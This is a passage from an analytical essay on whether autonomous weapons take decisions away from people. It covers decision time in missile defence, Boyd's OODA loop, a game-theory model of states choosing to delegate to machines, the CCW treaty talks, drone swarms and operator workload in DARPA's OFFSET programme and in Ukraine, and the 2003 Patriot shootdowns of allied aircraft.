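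Allen and Husain accept the first four steps of the argument, but Husain mostly does not accept the last. In the C4ISRNET interview *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017), he said that AI would shrink the OODA cycle "to nothingness". But he also said that hyperwar would not make Clausewitz's account of chance obsolete. Commanders would still supply intent, and "choosing to initiate hostilities is a decision that rests with them". In his later article, he writes of the "character and conduct" of war. Allen and Husain's historical precedents for hyperwar are cavalry, the rifled musket and Blitzkrieg, none of which changed war's nature by the removal standard.

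They are not entirely consistent about this. According to a summary by NSI, an American research company, the two men said in a talk that autonomous systems could blend the character of war with its nature. In the book extract, they promise "an infinite supply of tactical, operational, and strategic decision-making", which goes well beyond carrying out a commander's intent. In the same interview in which he left the start of a war to people, Husain also said that the opening cyber attacks could be "machine-initiated". Both statements can be true only if a person decides beforehand when the machine may begin.

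Some in China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have a similar idea. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) examines how the PLA thinks about AI. According to the summary from its publisher, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2017), "certain PLA thinkers" anticipate a "singularity", a point at which human minds can no longer keep pace with the speed of decisions and the tempo of combat. The PLA also recognises the importance of people and machines working together, according to the summary.

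Kania's study is evidence of what some officers expected, not of an agreed Chinese doctrine. The NZ Herald reported that she acknowledged much of the research was speculative, and quoted the study's claim that AI could change the *character* of warfare. Seven years later, Jacob Stokes of CNAS still saw no PLA weapons with "meaningful levels of autonomy enabled by AI". In January 2025, the army's newspaper discussed whether human-level AI would change war's violent and coercive character. The English translation, *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*, notes that many people regard current models as tools that improve existing weapons without causing a military revolution.

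Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger now at CNAS, also uses the phrase "battlefield singularity". He discussed it in October 2025 with the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez. According to her summary, he argues that armies are "inching" towards it and that the shift will take decades. CNAS's announcement of the interview, *Paul Scharre on How AI Could Transform the Nature of War* (2025), uses the word "hurtling" instead. The difference matters for policy because governments with decades to prepare can still choose what to automate.

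### How much time people have

Whether people have time to decide depends on the decision, and for some weapons it is possible to work out the time roughly. A warship's radar cannot see a low missile beyond the horizon. The usual approximation, which allows for the slight bending of radio waves in the atmosphere, is:

distance in km ≈ 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height), with both heights in metres

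A radar 20 metres up first detects a missile flying at 5 metres when it is about 28 km away (4.12 × (√20 + √5)). Dividing that distance by the missile's speed gives the time until impact.

| Event | Distance | Speed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower missile approaches a ship | 28 km | 300 m/s | 92 seconds |
| Faster missile approaches a ship | 28 km | 900 m/s | 31 seconds |
| Quadcopter flies to its target | 5 km | 20 m/s | 250 seconds |
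| Campaign | Varies | Varies | Weeks |

The missile times are upper limits. If the crew takes 30 seconds to work out what the radar has found, it has about a minute left against the slower missile and one second against the faster. If its last defence is a gun that reaches 2 km, the gun has under seven seconds to hit the slower missile and just over two to hit the faster. The speed argument is right that no officer can approve each burst in that time.

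Navies can gain some time by detecting missiles from further away. By the same formula, a radar in an aircraft at 3,000 metres could see the missile from about 235 km, if the radar were powerful enough to distinguish it from the waves. The crew would then have 13 minutes against the slower missile and more than four against the faster. So the time a crew has depends partly on what its navy pays for, as well as on the missile's speed.

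An attacker usually chooses when to attack, so speed puts less pressure on him than on the defender. The quadcopter's operator has the whole 250-second flight to look at the target and turn the quadcopter away, and could have spent the previous hour deciding whether to launch. The people under attack will probably notice it late, and if they see it at 500 metres, they have 25 seconds to respond.

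Attackers have other reasons to use autonomy. Husain and Allen mention that the radio link to a remotely piloted drone has delays and that an enemy can jam it. A drone that loses contact with its pilot has to finish the attack alone or give up, however much time remains. This is a good reason to put software on the drone, but it is a different argument from the claim that events move too fast for people to decide. A better radio link or a fibre-optic cable would solve the problem.

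During a campaign of weeks, a government has time to meet, change its aims, consult allies and offer terms, even though parts of the campaign may last seconds. The claim that people lack time therefore applies to the firing decision in close defence, much of the choice among incoming targets, and some responses to cyber attacks, which can take milliseconds. It does not apply to starting a war deliberately, setting its aims or agreeing to end it. It partly applies to escalation, because a single shot can cause it.

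Machines already make many of the decisions that the speed argument covers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) criticizes the political debate for often treating such weapons as a future development, although the Phalanx and the Harpy have been in use for decades. This is a problem for the speed argument, which predicts a change in war but has its best example in weapons that are decades old.

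### What Boyd meant by the loop

People who claim that the faster side wins cite John Boyd as their authority. James Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, argues that those who cite Boyd for speed have missed the main part of his theory. The familiar diagram shows four boxes in a circle, but in Boyd's fuller version, from a 1995 presentation, the most important part is orientation, which is how someone makes sense of what they observe.

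Orientation draws on upbringing, culture, earlier experience and new information. Boyd wrote that it "shapes the way we observe, the way we decide, the way we act". The results of each action feed back into orientation. A commander who misunderstands the enemy will look for the wrong signs and choose the wrong response. Going round the loop faster will not help unless something corrects the misunderstanding.

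Suppose an air-defence program has learned to recognise an enemy's drones by their flight paths. The enemy notices and sends cheap decoys along the same paths. The program quickly shoots them down and uses up its missiles before the real attack arrives. An officer deciding more slowly might wonder why the enemy had become so predictable, although people also fall for decoys.

Johnson links this to Clausewitz's observation that in war the will is directed at something that reacts. He accepts that automation works well where information is good and judgments are fairly predictable. Defending against an incoming missile meets both conditions better than dealing with an enemy government does. Marine Corps doctrine, quoted in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, similarly holds that a military decision is "not merely a mathematical computation" and requires the creative ability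 to devise a practical solution.

Husain draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same theory. He also describes small loops inside larger ones, but he treats the whole as a huge collection of perception, decision and action tasks, the kind of work he thinks computers do best. He and Johnson therefore disagree about whether understanding an enemy is another information-processing task, and Boyd's work doesn't settle the question.

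Boyd's loop may be too weak to support either of them. Johnson reports that some critics call it vague, unoriginal or even pseudoscience, and think it has little use outside air combat. He defends it as a helpful analogy that Boyd never intended as a tested model. But an analogy cannot establish that the side with the shorter cycle wins, especially in a war that lasts for years.

Johnson goes further, claiming that AI cannot effectively or reliably complement human judgment in strategy, let alone replace it. This is harder to accept, partly because he wrote in 2022 and part of his case depends on the limits of machine learning at that time. His argument also shows at most that delegating strategy to AI would be unwise. Governments have made unwise military decisions before, and if two of them handed strategy to unreliable machines, people would still have lost control of those decisions.

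An essay in the US Army War College's online journal, War Room (2026), argues for taking people out of the decision sequence. Even if human judgment is better in general, a system that processes targets at machine speed will require fast, complex decisions in conditions that suit people badly, so keeping them in the sequence could make the whole system perform worse. This seems right for missile defence. For a decision about whether to widen a war, the argument assumes that the answer must come in seconds, but a government can refuse to build a system that requires this.

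Johnson also doubts that armies can confine the effects of AI to the tactical level, which supports the other side. He expects people to rely on machine predictions when they make larger judgments, and he notes that small clashes can have large political results. Machines could therefore affect strategy even with a person in charge of it.

### Trucks, factories and orders given beforehand

How much software can speed up a military operation depends on how much of the operation's time is spent deciding. Suppose a brigade takes two hours to plan a move and ten hours to carry it out. Software that plans instantly would cut the total from twelve hours to ten, a saving of about 17 per cent. If a ship's crew takes 20 seconds to decide to launch an interceptor that then flies for 10 seconds, software that decides instantly would cut the total from 30 seconds to 10, a saving of about 67 per cent.

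Trevor Dupuy's figures for the two advances on Moscow are consistent with this, since Hitler's army, even with engines, was no faster than Napoleon's. Husain and Allen reply that robots will simplify supply, because a machine needs energy and ammunition but no food, and no medical team has to go into danger when one is lost. That would help, but someone would still have to bring batteries and shells to the front, and rivers, mud and broken bridges would still be in the way.

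Armies also have to replace the machines they lose. Husain put TB2 production at a minimum of one a week in 2021. At that rate, an army that lost ten in an afternoon would need ten weeks to replace them. Factories can expand, and smaller drones are much quicker to make, but a war depends more on production when machines destroy each other faster. Governments make the decisions about factories, conscription and foreign aid, and those decisions take months.

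Another objection is that delegating a decision in advance is itself a human decision. If the captain switches the Phalanx to automatic and it then does what she expected, it is misleading to say that no human decided.

This answers the speed argument only to the extent that the person could foresee what the machine would do. The captain can foresee a good deal, because the target, the place and the period are all narrowly limited. An officer who released a learning system for six months with orders to weaken the enemy's army could foresee very little. After that one decision, he would be leaving thousands of others to the machine, including some that could change what the war was about. Husain's phrase about commanders supplying "intent" is less reassuring than it sounds, because it covers both cases.

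Governments also delegated decisions in advance before they had autonomous weapons, by giving generals orders and then waiting for news. But a general can notice that the orders no longer make sense and ask for new ones. A government that delegates to software has to design it to pause for new orders, and will be tempted not to if it expects the enemy to exploit every pause.

### Whether rivals have to delegate

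That temptation is central to the argument. Levi Maxey writes in *Swarming the Battlefield* that if one country develops lethal autonomous weapons, it "will undoubtedly force others" to pursue them. Allen similarly argued in the talk that NSI summarized that America's adversaries are already investing heavily, and that if America lags it will decide more slowly, suffer more surprises and hit fewer targets. Force India's *AI, Autonomy, and the Third Offset Strategy*, an extract on the Pentagon's plans to use AI to regain its lead, suggests that the first side to master algorithmic warfare may gain a decisive edge. But the networks it describes combine people with machines, so gaining that edge would not require removing the people.

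A simple game shows when the word "force" is justified. Two states each choose whether to leave decisions to people or delegate them to machines. The payoffs are invented, and higher numbers are better. If neither delegates, each gets 3. If only one delegates, it gets 4 because it is faster, and its rival gets 1. If both delegate, neither has an advantage in speed, and each gets 2. Each state that delegates also loses *c* from its payoff to account for accidents, such as malfunctions and attacks on the wrong targets.

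| | Second state retains | Second state delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **First state retains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 − *c* |
| **First state delegates** | 4 − *c*, 1 | 2 − *c*, 2 − *c* |

Suppose first that accidents don't lower either state's payoff. A state then gets 4 instead of 3 by delegating if its rival keeps people in charge of decisions, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival also delegates. Delegating is therefore the dominant choice, meaning that it is better whatever the rival does. Both states delegate and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if neither had delegated. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which people usually have in mind when they say that competition leaves no choice.

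Before subtracting the loss from accidents, *c*, delegating gains a state exactly 1 whatever its rival does, so it remains dominant if *c* is below 1. If *c* is above 1, keeping the decision with humans is dominant, and neither state needs a treaty or any trust in the other to hold back. If *c* is exactly 1, both states are indifferent. Rivals are therefore forced to delegate only if delegation is safe enough, which people who make the speed argument usually assume without showing it.

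The sharp threshold depends on the payoffs chosen. If being the only slow side is a disaster, with a payoff of 0 instead of 1, there is a middle range of accident losses in which each state does best to copy the other. With a loss of 1.5, for example, a state does better to keep humans in charge of decisions if its rival does (3 against 2.5), but to delegate if its rival delegates (0.5 against 0). Each state's choice then depends on what it believes about the other, and a false report that the enemy has automated its forces could be enough to start the race.

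Beliefs of this kind are hard to check. Husain argues that AI, unlike a nuclear weapon, is not a "great big tangible thing" that inspectors can detect or ban. A software change that satellites cannot detect may allow a drone to attack without the pilot's approval it needed the day before.

The game also leaves out accidents that hurt the other side. Suppose an accident lowers the payoff of the state that delegated by 0.5 and its rival's by 1. Each state still does better by delegating, whatever its rival does, because it counts only its own loss. But if both delegate, each ends up with 0.5 instead of the 3 it would get if neither did. A war started by a malfunction would be an accident of this kind. In peacetime, when their weapons have been used only against test targets, leaders may also underestimate the harm accidents can do.

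Real governments decide separately for different weapons whether to delegate decisions to machines. A gun that shoots at incoming missiles benefits greatly from speed and, in the right waters, accidents would do modest harm. With a system that could launch a strike on an enemy's capital, an accident would do enormous harm, and automation may save only minutes. The game predicts that states will let the gun fire on its own but keep the decision to strike a capital for people, and so far they appear to have done so. *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems*, an article in the Dakota Digital Review, argues that the pursuit of speed through automation has reduced resilience, and that this loss was "not fated but a choice" that came from a particular American military philosophy.

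### Rules at home and in Geneva

Rules could slow the race by making it harder to delegate decisions to machines or by giving each side better reason to trust the other. US Directive 3000.09 makes delegation slightly harder. The 2023 version requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. But it exempts human-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attack, where people have the least time to decide.

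The Defense Department's directive does little to restrain competition. The department can rewrite it, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. A rival's sudden lead in autonomous weapons is the sort of event officials would call urgent. The directive also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but doesn't specify what is appropriate when the enemy gets faster.

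Better testing may even encourage delegation. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants certification before the Pentagon awards a contract, so that the armed forces and Congress know where a system can be trusted and when it will probably fail. That is sensible, but if testing reduces the loss from accidents in the game from 1.2 to 0.8, delegating becomes the dominant choice, and safer weapons would lead to wider use.

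International rules could do more, because they would bind rivals at the same time. Governments have discussed them for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. The CCW's review conference in December 2021 ended without a mandate to negotiate a new treaty, after resistance from Russia, the United States and others. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported that the conference sent the matter back to the experts and reaffirmed principles from 2019, under which people must remain responsible for the use of these weapons at all times. The principles are not binding, and a state can hold a commander responsible for a weapon he had no time to stop.

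The next review conference, in November 2026, got somewhat further. Before it, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters. Russia's procedural objections had already forced the cancellation of several formal meetings, as The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reported, and the final session ran past four in the morning.

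Under the two-year compromise, government experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told reporters that the path to a binding instrument was "still open", according to Anews. Human Rights Watch called the result "pushing the can down the road". Both descriptions are fair, because the states have agreed to write an instrument but any one of them can still prevent it from becoming law. Three of the states with the most to gain from the weapons have already shown reluctance.

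In 2021 a spokesman for the campaign Stop Killer Robots suggested that willing states should first agree among themselves, then put pressure on the rest, as happened with anti-personnel mines. The mine treaty changed what many armies buy, but the United States and Russia never joined it. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could make it more embarrassing to let machines decide, without giving either country much reason to trust the other.

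The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the others. Such rules would probably still allow a gun that shoots down missiles. They would mostly forbid weapons whose users have more than a few seconds to decide, so governments could accept much of the proposal without giving up the defences that most need speed.

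## Swarms and the number of decisions one person can make

An operator with one drone may spend four minutes studying its target, but with a hundred drones she can't spend that long on each, even if they fly slowly. Swarms could therefore take decisions away from people even when a person would have enough time to make any one of them.

Armies want swarms largely because they are short of people. Even the smallest drones can need up to six people to control and maintain them, unless they follow a pre-programmed path, according to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*. Ukraine hopes software will let one person operate several drones. Mukhina (2026) reports in *One pilot, five bombers* that a Ukrainian unit, Lasar's Group, has put a single operator in charge of a whole raid.

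### How the machines coordinate

Starlings fly as a flock without a leader because each bird reacts to the birds near it. Engineers imitate this by giving every drone a few rules: keep a minimum distance from neighbours, match their speed and direction, and don't stray too far from them. Suppose the minimum distance is 10 metres and a gust pushes one drone to within 6 metres of the next. The second drone moves away, which may bring it too close to a third, which then moves too. The group spreads out again without the operator instructing it, and no drone needs to know where all the others are.

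These rules prevent collisions but give the drones no information about the enemy, so the drones also share what they sense. If one drone's camera picks out a vehicle, that drone sends the vehicle's position to the rest, and drones that have not seen it can fly towards it. The messages can go through a central station or pass from drone to drone. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) reports that with a central station, two neighbouring robots could communicate only if both were connected to it. In a town that was not always possible, which made collisions more likely. The system described in the paper relays messages between robots instead.

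The group also has to divide up the work. One method is an auction, in which each machine calculates how much of a resource, usually time or battery, it would use on a task and broadcasts the figure as a bid. In *Hierarchies define the scalability of robot swarms* (2024), robots bid for their positions in the chain formation that takes them to a target.

Suppose drone A could reach a truck in 40 seconds and a gun in 60, while drone B would need 50 seconds for the truck and 120 for the gun. If each went to the nearer target, both would attack the truck. If they auctioned the truck first, with flying time as the bid, A would win it and B would have to fly for 120 seconds to the gun. Sending A to the gun and B to the truck would get a drone to both targets within 60 seconds, so better software compares whole combinations before assigning targets. All of these methods use only flying time, which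 doesn't show whether the truck is an ambulance, so someone has to check that before the targets are assigned or it won't be checked at all.

Simpler weapons attack targets in a fixed order. Crews can fire Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missiles, which entered service more than 20 years ago, in a salvo. The first missile attacks the highest-priority target and the second attacks the next. The Straits Times article describes a similar order for Russia's V2U drones, whose wings have different colours. A red drone might take the first target and an orange one the second. If the orange drone's camera shows that the red one has missed, the orange drone attacks the red one's target instead.

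### One attack, choice by choice

The Ukrainian company Swarmer makes the software for some of the best-documented small swarms. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Uses Autonomous Drone Swarm Against Russian Forces* describes its standard operation, in which one drone scouts and two others drop small bombs on a Russian trench. SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* adds that the scout maps the route and the bombers settle their order of attack. Put together, the choices look roughly like this:

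| Choice | Who or what makes it |
|---|---|
| Which area to search | The operator |
| What route to take | The scout drone |
| Whether this trench is the target | The operator |
| Whether to attack it | The operator |
| Which bomber goes first | The two bombers as a group |
| When to release each bomb | The bomber carrying it |
| Whether to call off the mission | The operator |

The machines handle the route, order and timing, much of which pilots would otherwise manage by hand. The operator decides what to attack and whether to attack it. This division works well for a trench because it is a single target that doesn't move, so approving the attack and approving the target are the same decision.

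When the target is a larger group, approving the strike and selecting the individual targets are different decisions. Forces News reports that once a person has approved a strike, the drones in the first wave identify and acquire their individual targets independently. If an operator approves an attack on a column of 30 vehicles, the swarm selects which vehicles to hit.

### More decisions than people

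Suppose a swarm of 100 drones refers every target to a person, and each drone requests one decision every five minutes. Someone who needs 20 seconds to look at the picture, compare it with what she knows about the area and answer can handle 15 requests in that time. The swarm would therefore need seven people working almost without pause. One person would have 3 seconds per request.

The general rule is:

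people needed = number of drones × seconds of judgment per request ÷ seconds between requests from each drone

With 1,000 drones instead of 100, the answer is 67 people. With 100 drones and a full minute for each judgment, it is 20.

Seven people are too few in practice, because requests don't arrive evenly. If requests come at random, averaging one every three seconds, each waits an average of about 26 seconds before anybody looks at it, according to a standard queueing approximation. An eighth person cuts the average wait to about 4 seconds. But drones in a swarm tend to reach the enemy together, and if all 100 send a request at once, seven people need five minutes to answer them all.

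Robotics researchers have a measure for this, called fan-out, which is the number of similar robots one person can operate effectively:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance falls below a set minimum, and interaction time is how long a person then attends to it. In the example, a drone works alone for 280 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, so the fan-out is (280 + 20) ÷ 20, or 15 again.

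An engineer can raise fan-out by shortening interaction time or lengthening neglect time. A better screen may shorten an interaction by a few seconds, but if a person needs 20 seconds to distinguish a soldier from a farmer, she will make worse judgments if the system allows her only three. The easiest way to lengthen neglect time is to have the drone request input less often, and if it never does, fan-out has no upper limit. A high ratio of machines to people may therefore mean that people have stopped making the decisions.

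One person would still be 85 answers short every five minutes even if every drone in the example could circle harmlessly while it waited, so the problem does not depend on speed. Unlike a ship with a missile seconds away, an army could solve this problem by assigning more people to answer requests, but it would then lose much of the saving for which it bought the swarm.

### One operator and a hundred robots

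The best evidence on how many robots one person can supervise comes from DARPA's OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme. Two industrial teams built swarms of small drones and wheeled robots and tested them in mock towns where the US military trains for urban fighting. Taranta and colleagues report that at the last of six exercises, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, one user on the team led by Northrop Grumman controlled 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground.

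The other team, led by Raytheon BBN, measured how this kind of work affected the operator. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes a commander who was out of sight of the robots and used a virtual-reality headset to view a three-dimensional model of the town. The commander launched a plan the team had prepared, then gave further orders, such as to survey a particular building. The software could pick suitable robots nearby, and each robot navigated on its own. Printed tags around the town represented civilians, hostile fighters, explosives and the person the swarm was hunting.

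Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and the noise in the room. A program used these readings to estimate the commander's workload every five seconds, with 60 as the threshold for overload. Across 12 shifts, 377 of the 12,181 usable estimates, about 3 per cent, reached the threshold.

Overload depended on more than the number of robots. On the day distinguished visitors came to watch, the commander tried to get as many robots moving as possible, and 16 per cent of the estimates in the first 35 minutes showed overload. The longest unbroken spell of overload, four and a quarter minutes, came the next day, when the radio network kept failing and hardly any robots were moving. One commander reported feeling "red lined" when the software could not be trusted to choose robots and each had to be picked by hand. The same commander said "We were flying blind"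 of another occasion, when the robots' reported positions were at least half a minute out of date.

Adams and colleagues answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, but the result is narrower than that answer suggests. They had only two commanders, both of whom had helped develop the system. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the team couldn't measure visual workload, probably one of the heaviest parts of the job. They instead used average values from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft. In the two-hour shift with the visitors, the commander deployed 103 different vehicles, but the team had only 91 real ones that day, so at least 12 were simulated.

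The commander also had help from colleagues, who changed batteries, watched for accidents and ran the network. One colleague's job was to say which plans and orders to issue.

The printed tags matter most to the question of who decides, because a robot that read a tag looked up its number and learned whether it stood for a civilian or a fighter. Nobody had to judge that from a blurred picture. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system with more recognition errors might increase the workload. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises, but it was of little use outdoors because the pictures were poor and the connection was limited. The robots were out of contact altogether inside buildings.

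At one point on the visitors' day, the commander issued 14 orders in about a minute, which Adams and colleagues call a very high number. The lone operator in the example above would receive 20 requests a minute throughout the mission. OFFSET showed that one person can direct about a hundred machines if most of them need no attention most of the time, but not that one person can judge targets for that many machines.

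### What swarms have done in Ukraine

Blue News' *Ukraine relies on AI-controlled swarms of drones* (2026) reports that Swarmer's chief executive, Alex Fink, dates the first combat use of the company's swarm technology to April 2024. Ukrainian forces used it first to lay mines and later to attack Russian soldiers, vehicles and infrastructure. A Ukrainian officer told The Wall Street Journal that his unit had used it more than 100 times, usually with three drones. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025) reports that other units had flown up to eight drones together and that Swarmer had tested 25. The software lets three people (a planner, a navigator and an operator) run a mission that would otherwise take nine.

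Fink says the drones spread out over an area by themselves, and then either pilots fly the attacks by hand or operators select the targets and the drones carry out the attacks. He says his company does not yet trust the technology to judge whether a target is relevant. Mind's *Lords of the Swarm* likewise reports that Swarmer's software suggests the best way to reach a target and that a person makes the final decision to strike. In Pasika, a system from another Ukrainian firm, Sine Engineering, the drones fly to an area and circle there until someone orders them to attack targets the operator has identified. A National Guard operator told The Straits Times that this had helped stop massed Russian assaults that might have been too quick for drones flown one at a time.

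According to these accounts, a person approves the target before the attack. Most of the accounts come from companies with products to sell, and outsiders can't easily check what a crew does under fire. But a crew using three drones against one trench has little reason to skip the approval, because it takes so little time.

How common swarms are depends on what counts as one. Ukraine's Arms Monitor cites a report of more than 100,000 combat missions with Swarmer's technology, but it is unclear from that figure how many drones flew in each mission or how closely they coordinated. The British think tank RUSI finds in *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* that swarms have not been used "on any meaningful scale" on Ukraine's battlefields. In May 2026 the director of Ukraine's military AI centre said they were still in a test phase. These claims can all be true if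 units regularly fly groups of three while large swarms remain experimental.

Swarmer's co-founder Serhii Kupriienko defines a swarm strictly, as a group of drones in which each has full information about the others and can act without a leader. Size alone would not make Russia's mass Shahed drone attacks swarms under this definition. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) says people routinely call them swarms, and lists "swarm" among the most overused words of the war.

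Using many drones does not by itself leave too few people to make the decisions. If a hundred drones have a hundred pilots, a hundred people are choosing targets. If planners give each of a hundred long-range drones a fixed address before launch, people have again made every choice, and they may have had days to do it. People can also control machines that have no soldiers beside them. In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that Ukraine had captured a Russian position with only drones and ground robots. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* notes that in a comparable operation in 2024, people drove the ground robots by remote control.

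According to de Roucy-Rochegonde, France plans to equip its army from the summer of 2027 with a robotic combat unit that has about 15 ground robots and 60 drones and could carry out missions with full autonomy.

### Group behaviour that nobody specified

A swarm can also do things that no person chose and no single drone was programmed to do, even when every drone follows its rules. If a V2U drone loses sight of the one ahead of it in the order of attack, it may attack before its turn and lead the drones behind it to do the same.

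Something similar happened at Fort Campbell when the commander launched dozens of robots at once. Each planned its own route, and many blocked one another. The team had prepared an order for this, called Nudge, which moved a stuck robot a short distance so that it could plan a new route.

A traffic jam in a training town is harmless, but a comparable fault in armed drones might not be. Suppose each drone treats an attack by a neighbour as evidence that enemies are nearby. If one drone mistakes a tractor for a military vehicle and hits it, the others will need less evidence to attack the next tractor, and each further mistake will reduce the evidence they need again. Testing one drone alone would not reveal this fault, because it lies in how the drones affect each other.

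Testing small groups of drones only partly shows how a large swarm will behave, because the number of pairs that can affect each other grows much faster than the number of drones. Three drones form 3 pairs, 25 form 300, and 100 form 4,950. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025) calls for more research on how to control a swarm, whether from outside or through a few leaders within it. Until there are good answers, an operator who releases a large swarm may know exactly how each drone works and still be unable to predict what they will do together. She can foresee less than the captain who switches the Phalanx to automatic.

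### Whether the operator has moved up

On one reading, swarms give the operator a more senior job. Instead of flying a drone, she sets aims and limits for a group, as an officer does. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) describes an OFFSET interface whose user never has to command a particular robot, just as a company commander doesn't choose the target of every rifle. The user marks on a touchscreen where the robots should concentrate, the robots spread out to match, and the user watches the result before drawing the next pattern.

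The comparison with the company commander also supports the opposite reading, that people have lost the choice that matters. When a commander leaves a choice to a rifleman, the rifleman can hold fire if a man in front of him raises his hands. No person makes that choice when a swarm's operator leaves it to a drone, even though the operator may well have moved up to a role like the commander's.

Which reading fits depends on what she approves. If she approves an attack on one trench, she has handed only the flying and the timing to the machines. If she approves attacks on every military vehicle within ten square kilometres over the next two hours, she has set an aim and the machines choose whom to attack. Software can still follow some of her limits fairly reliably, such as a boundary on a map, a time limit or a maximum number of strikes, even when the group behaves in ways she did not expect.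 But a drone can follow a rule against attacking civilians only if it can tell who is a civilian, which is the judgment she had no time to make.

The swarms documented in Ukraine are mostly close to the trench, so they don't yet show people losing the choice of target on a large scale. They may matter more for who can fight. De Roucy-Rochegonde argues that swarms let even the weakest actors field large numbers of machines, because one operator can now control several. That bears on the degree standard and on Arendt's fear of a ruler who could use violence without other people's support. The commanders at Fort Campbell were still far from that position, because most of their drones could fly for only 10 to 20 minutes before colleagues had to change the batteries.

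## Attacks carried out without a human decision on the target

For decades armed forces have let machines fire without anyone approving the individual target, mostly at missiles that arrive too quickly for a person to respond. Few of these engagements have a detailed public record. The best documented are two from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when the Patriot, an American ground-based air-defence system, mistakenly shot down a British and an American aircraft.

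In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, a psychologist who had worked on the system for the US Army since the late 1970s, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, an occasional wrong shot would have mattered little. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, and the Army introduced it in 1984 with guidance that crews should not use automatic mode.

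Patriot crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, because intercepting a ballistic missile involves too many steps in too little time for a person to handle each one. There were reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but no shootdowns. The Army then came to rely on automatic mode. Hawley writes that he argued for caution in 1992, without success.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

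At 2.48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile crew shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado as it began its descent to its base in Kuwait, returning from Iraq. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a radar symbol indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The system sent out the coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and their missile killed both airmen instantly.

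The RAF's board of inquiry found many causes. The software recognised anti-radiation missiles by criteria broad enough to cover types from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, and a descending Tornado met them. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that gave the crew no warning. The battery hadn't loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted query. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace. (The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the crew was on its own, not that the machine was.)

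Training also mattered, because Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had little practice at recognising false alarms. According to the aviation magazine FlightGlobal, this crew was newly trained and was monitoring up to 50 tracks. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within their rules.

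In the British account, people decided to fire at the Tornado, but the software had classified the aircraft and they had almost nothing to check the classification against. Hawley puts more of the blame for this shootdown and the next on the automatic mode and the Army's naive trust in it.

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted to recheck any target before firing again. They had crews put their launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, according to Hawley, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries under him were in automatic mode. The first launcher to become ready fired a missile that destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White.

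Nobody had decided to fire the Patriot missile, but an operator can abort one in flight, and an Army board concluded that there had been enough evidence to do so. The board recommended a reprimand for the director. Hawley considered this unwarranted and a case of hindsight bias. White's father, who had been a combat pilot in Vietnam, did not hold the crews responsible either, according to press reports archived by the AI Incident Database.

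The Defense Science Board (2005), an independent committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's whole record in the war. Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. They almost certainly succeeded each time, and none of the missiles did any damage. But Patriot also shot down two coalition aircraft. Those shootdowns made up 18 per cent of its 11 engagements, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. The rate per sortie was far lower, at one in 20,500, because coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days.

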